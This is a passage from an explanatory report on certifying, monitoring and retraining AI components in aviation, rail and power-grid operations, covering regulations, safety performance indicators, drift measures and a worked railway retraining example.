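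Issue 03 also proposes a credit for safety benefits. If an AI demonstrably makes operations safer overall, its developers may work to an assurance level one step lower, unless a failure could be catastrophic. Certification has traditionally ignored the accidents that a new system prevents, so the credit would remove an obstacle to useful tools. It is also easy to misuse, because developers can reduce assurance before the tool has been in service, when its safety benefit is still an estimate.

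Developers also lacked a finished standard for meeting the rules. The European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE have been writing one together for both aircraft equipment and air traffic systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected it in mid-2026, but *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reported that it was still in draft in October, with a target date of 31 December. The standard's first edition will cover only the two least critical of the four main assurance levels.

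The American aviation authority, the FAA, started from individual applications instead of general rules. It agreed with the supplier Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that the joint standard concentrates on the development process and gives too little guidance on evaluating the finished model. This difference matters for retraining because a company can reuse an approved process for the next version but must measure every finished model again.

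### Rail: a rule for deciding which changes are significant

European railways have a binding rule on change, Regulation (EU) No 402/2013. Before making a change that affects safety, the company must decide whether it is significant. It considers six criteria:

- the worst credible result of a failure, allowing for protection outside the system
- how novel the change is
- how complex it is
- whether the company can monitor its effects and intervene
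- whether the company can reverse it
- how it adds up with earlier changes that the company judged not significant

Retraining a dispatching agent that works behind an interlocking scores well on the first criterion, because the interlocking still prevents a collision, but badly on novelty. The last criterion stops a company that retrains every month from treating each change as too small to matter. If the change is significant, an independent body must assess how the company has managed the risk, and the company must declare in writing that it has controlled the hazards.

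The standards provide the engineering detail. EN 50126 describes the life of a railway system from concept to decommissioning, including how its performance is monitored in operation. EN 50129 sets out the content of the safety case. EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 as the software standard in 2023, but its annex on AI is general and leaves each railway to set its own thresholds for the model.

### Power and the standards for all sectors

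In 2024, NERC, which writes the reliability standards for the North American grid, published a white paper on AI in real-time grid operations. The white paper is not binding, but NERC's mandatory standards apply whatever technology a company uses. One requires transmission operators to assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes, and another requires companies to control changes to critical computer systems. Neither sets a test for machine-learning systems that advise operators.

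Guidance for control systems in every sector followed in December 2025, with CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA is the American cybersecurity agency, and eight other agencies from seven countries in all joined in writing it. "Operational technology" means the computers and devices that control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary, but several of its recommendations could go straight into a safety case:

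- Test the AI on separate equipment first, then on realistic equipment outside live operation, and only then in production.
- Set thresholds at which the system returns to control without AI.
- Log the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity of its own, so that investigators can tell its actions from those of people and other machines.
- Require suppliers to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice.
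- Agree when the network company may switch the AI features off.

CISA also says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment. It notes that international AI standards are written mainly for office computing, which helps explain why grid companies find so little guidance to follow.

The general safety standard IEC 61508 offers limited help, since its 2010 edition mentions AI mainly to advise against using it to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. A technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), goes further. It classifies AI by whether it forms part of a safety function, influences one indirectly (for example, by triggering it more often) or is fully separate from it. It also distinguishes between technology that existing safety standards cover, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no adequate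 methods exist. ISO and IEC designed a three-part successor, TS 22440, to add requirements, guidance and worked examples, but neither the report nor its successor is law.

### The AI Act and critical infrastructure

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its duties for high-risk AI had not begun by late 2026. These duties include risk management, data quality, technical records, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The EU Council approved changes to the Act in June 2026, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the changes postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists individually, and the later one to AI built into regulated products.

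The Act's list of critical infrastructure includes safety components in the supply of electricity, but not railways or air traffic, which the Act covers through their own safety laws. A supplier may have to decide whether a tool that advises on grid congestion counts as a safety component. If it does, the supplier assesses its own product and signs a declaration without an outside assessor, which is a weaker check than railways already apply to their signalling.

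Under the Act, a supplier has to repeat the assessment if a change affects compliance and goes beyond what the supplier planned for in the original assessment. Systems already in service when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A grid company may therefore be tempted to keep an outdated model rather than retrain it, to avoid bringing the system under the Act.

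The table sorts these documents by status and shows what each asks when a company changes a model.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation (EU) 2017/373, air traffic | Binding | Assess the change and notify the authority |
| NPA 2025-07, aviation | Proposed | Train offline and introduce the update through documented change control |
| Regulation (EU) No 402/2013, rail | Binding | Decide whether the change is significant, and if so have it assessed independently |
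| EN 50126 and EN 50129, rail | Standards, binding through law or contract | Review the hazards and update the safety case |
| NERC reliability standards, power | Binding in North America | Authorise changes to critical computer systems |
| AI Act, high-risk duties for electricity | Law, with duties from 2 December 2027 | Repeat the assessment if the change is substantial and unplanned |
| CISA's guidance, all sectors | Voluntary | Validate the model in simulation before deployment |

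### Safety performance indicators

In the American standard UL 4600, a safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to one claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the company has reason to think the claim is false. Punctuality is not such an indicator, because trains can run on time even when the claims about safety are false.

Suppose a railway's agent recommends the order of trains on single-track lines, and a guard blocks any move that would cause gridlock. The guard misses one such move in 1,000. The safety case assumes that the agent proposes no more than four a month:

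4 × 12 ÷ 1,000 = 0.048 missed moves a year, or about one every 21 years

The company can count the blocked moves, but it should not raise the alarm at five, because the count varies by chance even if the average stays at four. The next table shows the effect of three alarm thresholds, assuming that blocked moves occur independently.

| Alarm at this many blocked moves in a month | False alarms if the average is still 4 | Average time to notice that it has doubled to 8 |
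|---|---|---|
| 7 | One every 9 months | 1.5 months |
| 10 | One every 10 years | 3.5 months |
| 13 | One every 300 years | 16 months |

A threshold of ten looks sensible here. The doubled rate would lead to a missed move about every ten years, so a delay of three or four months adds little risk. If a missed move could kill people within minutes, the company would have to accept the lower threshold and its false alarms.

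A very low count can also be a warning. If the guard blocks an average of four moves a month, a month with none should happen only about once in 55 months. Such a month may mean that the agent has improved or that the guard has stopped working.

A grid operator could count how many plans fail the N-1 check, or how often measured flow exceeds simulated flow by more than the margin in the safety case. An air traffic control provider could count how often a sector exceeds its capacity within an hour of the tool's recommendation. These events all happen before anyone is hurt, and often enough to count. A collision rate would measure safety more directly, but operators would learn about problems too late to prevent harm.

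The company must also decide in advance what happens when an indicator crosses its threshold. If it waits until then to decide, the managers who depend on the tool's savings may find reasons to dismiss the result. A written rule could require the line to go back to dispatching without AI until an independent engineer has found the cause.

### Detecting drift

Indicators react only after the component's behaviour has changed. Engineers can sometimes see trouble earlier by comparing recent inputs with the training data. One common measure is the population stability index:

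PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p ÷ q)

For each range of an input, *q* is its share of the training data and *p* its share of recent data. Suppose midday electricity demand was low on 20 per cent of training days, medium on 60 and high on 20. After many households install solar panels, the shares become 40, 50 and 10 per cent:

0.2 × ln(2) + (−0.1) × ln(0.833) + (−0.1) × ln(0.5) ≈ 0.23

The index is zero if nothing has changed. Analysts often treat values above 0.25 as a large shift, but that rule comes from credit scoring and has no particular meaning for safety. A company should set its own threshold by feeding the model deliberately shifted data in a simulator and noting the index value at which the model's advice gets worse.

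Checking each input separately can miss a dangerous combination. Strong wind and low demand may each be common in the training data but never occur there on the same night. The index can also react to harmless changes, such as the arrival of winter, unless engineers compare data from the same time of year, such as one January with another.

Monitoring the inputs cannot detect a change in the correct output. If the company lowers a power line's thermal limit after an inspection, the same demand and wind now require a different plan. To find such errors, engineers have to compare the output with reality. This is easy for a demand forecast, because the true demand is known the next day, but much harder for an obstacle detector, because nobody records the people it misses unless another sensor or a driver notices them.

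Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that organisations will have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. The records should include the version of the model that produced each output. Investigators could not confirm the cause of the Cambrian failure because staff had overwritten the logs, and a learned component would be even harder to reconstruct from memory.

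### One retraining, step by step

In December the railway introduces a new timetable with more trains on its single-track lines. The guard blocks 12 of the agent's moves in January, above the threshold of ten. The company might then proceed as follows:

1. Dispatchers take back the decisions on the affected lines, as the written rule requires.
2. Engineers look for the cause and find that the agent handles the new meeting points badly. They rule out a fault in the guard or the data feed.
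3. They go through the safety case and mark every claim that depends on the agent or the timetable.
4. They update the simulator, check it against recent train movements, and set aside new test situations that the developers may not see.
5. The developers retrain the agent. They store its weights, data, settings and code under a new version number.
6. An independent team repeats the tests and compares the new version with the old one, case by case.
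7. The company decides whether the change is significant, and has it assessed if so.
8. The new version runs in shadow mode, then on one line, then on all of them.

The comparison in step 6 matters because a new version can score higher overall and still make new mistakes. If the old version handled 9,700 of 10,000 test situations acceptably and the new one handles 9,800, the new version may have corrected 250 mistakes and introduced 150. Reviewers need to see those 150 situations, especially since dispatchers have learned to trust the agent in them.

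Shadow running, in which the agent receives live data without affecting the trains, finds differences that the simulator misses. If the agent makes 200 recommendations a day and the old and new versions disagree on 3 per cent, there will be 180 disagreements in a month, which an expert can review in 30 hours at ten minutes each. This review will not find mistakes that both versions make. Shadow running also cannot show how the new version handles the results of its own decisions, because its decisions do not move the trains. The trial on one line is needed to test this separately.

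Some of the evidence survives the retraining:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Interlocking and train protection | Survives if the agent still has no way to bypass them |
| Proof of the gridlock guard | Survives if track layout, train lengths and the agent's commands stay within its assumptions |
| List of hazards | Survives after a review for the new timetable |
| Tests of speed on the operational computer | A short repeat is enough if the network has the same size and structure |
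| Description of the training data | Renew |
| Accuracy, robustness and proved properties of the network | Renew in full |
| Average number of blocked moves | Measure again |
| Trials of how well dispatchers catch its mistakes | Repeat, because the mistakes are different |
| Failure-free record in service | Starts again, except for what the company can justify carrying over |

According to the table, a company that built its safety case on protection outside the agent can keep more of it after a change than one that relied on the agent's accuracy, which would lose almost all of its case.

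The leader of the test team must sign to confirm that the results belong to this exact version. If the change is significant, the independent assessor signs a report on how the company managed the risk. A manager with authority over the railway's operations then signs the declaration that the hazards are under control. The network company must make this declaration even if the supplier did all the technical work, because only the company knows the timetable, the staff and the other changes under way. In air traffic, the company's own safety assessment replaces the declaration, and the authority chooses whether to review it. A grid company would usually have to assign these roles itself.

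A change smaller than retraining can also call for reassessment. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that under EASA's guidance, a new computer or development environment calls for an analysis of which objectives to reassess, because the earlier approval does not carry over automatically. A new processor may round numbers differently, which seldom matters but can change a decision when two options score almost the same.

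Companies should also keep the old version, but returning to it is not always safe. It has the full set of evidence, but that evidence covers last year's timetable, and in this case the old version triggered the alarm. Dispatching without AI is the better fallback, provided the dispatchers are still in practice.

### The same change in a deterministic chain

Now suppose the railway adds a siding, and engineers change 20 of the 10,000 possible updates in an interlocking. For 50 safety rules, SafeCap would in principle have to prove this many statements again:

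50 × 20 = 1,000 out of 500,000

The other proofs still apply, as long as none of them depends on a changed rule. The tool takes only minutes, so a cautious company can repeat them all. An engineer can also read the 20 changes and explain what each is for, whereas retraining may slightly alter every weight in a neural network.

Giving conventional software this advantage is not always justified. When the supplier of the British flight-planning system rewrote part of the program, the rewrite removed a useful check, and nobody noticed until the system failed two years later. After retraining a network, the company has to test everything again, which is expensive but makes it less likely to assume that nothing else has changed.

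### Should a component keep learning in service?

Aviation regulators want the model frozen during operation. In the Halldale article, EASA says that its proposal does not permit learning during operation in certified environments, and that developers must train offline and introduce each update through a controlled process. The FAA likewise distinguishes "learned" AI from "learning" AI and will begin with learned AI. An agent that adjusts its weights every night produces 365 versions a year, and each is replaced long before it could complete a month in shadow mode.

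A model that is frozen between approvals becomes outdated. If a grid company retrains its adviser once a year and needs four months for the approval, the newest training data is four months old on the first day of service and 16 months old on the last. The adviser may perform worst during the same changes that operators find difficult. CISA recommends continuously updating models with new operational data, which is hard to reconcile with a year between approvals, although it also recommends validating them in simulation before deployment.

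Winther and Fredriksen take the opposing view for their guarded designs, concluding that learning can continue if an assured guard prevents harm whatever the component does. The AI Act also allows for this, because it does not count changes as substantial if the supplier defined and assessed them beforehand, even when the system makes them by learning in service. A company could therefore specify in advance how far the component may change and prove that the guard covers the whole range.

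A guard does not remove every objection to a component that keeps learning in service. The component may learn to work closer to the limits of the envelope, so that the backup has to take over more often than the safety case assumed. Operators cannot get to know an advisory system's weaknesses if those weaknesses change every week. A system that learns from operators' choices can also reinforce its own errors, because when a busy operator accepts a poor plan it recommended, the acceptance becomes evidence that the plan was good. An attacker who can influence the data the component learns from can change the model without touching the software.

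The company should freeze the model for obstacle detection and any other task without an assured guard. Learning in service is defensible for a component that runs behind a guard and only optimises, such as one that saves energy by letting trains coast. The company would need to store every version, count the takeovers, and have the system return automatically to the last approved version, or to control without AI, when the count passes its limit.

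Limited adaptation is easier to defend. For example, a demand forecaster could keep its network frozen and learn only a correction of up to 2 per cent in either direction. Engineers can then test the forecaster at both ends of that range and add 2 per cent to the margin in the guard. The correction follows gradual changes, such as the spread of solar panels, and when it reaches its limit, the company knows to retrain the network.
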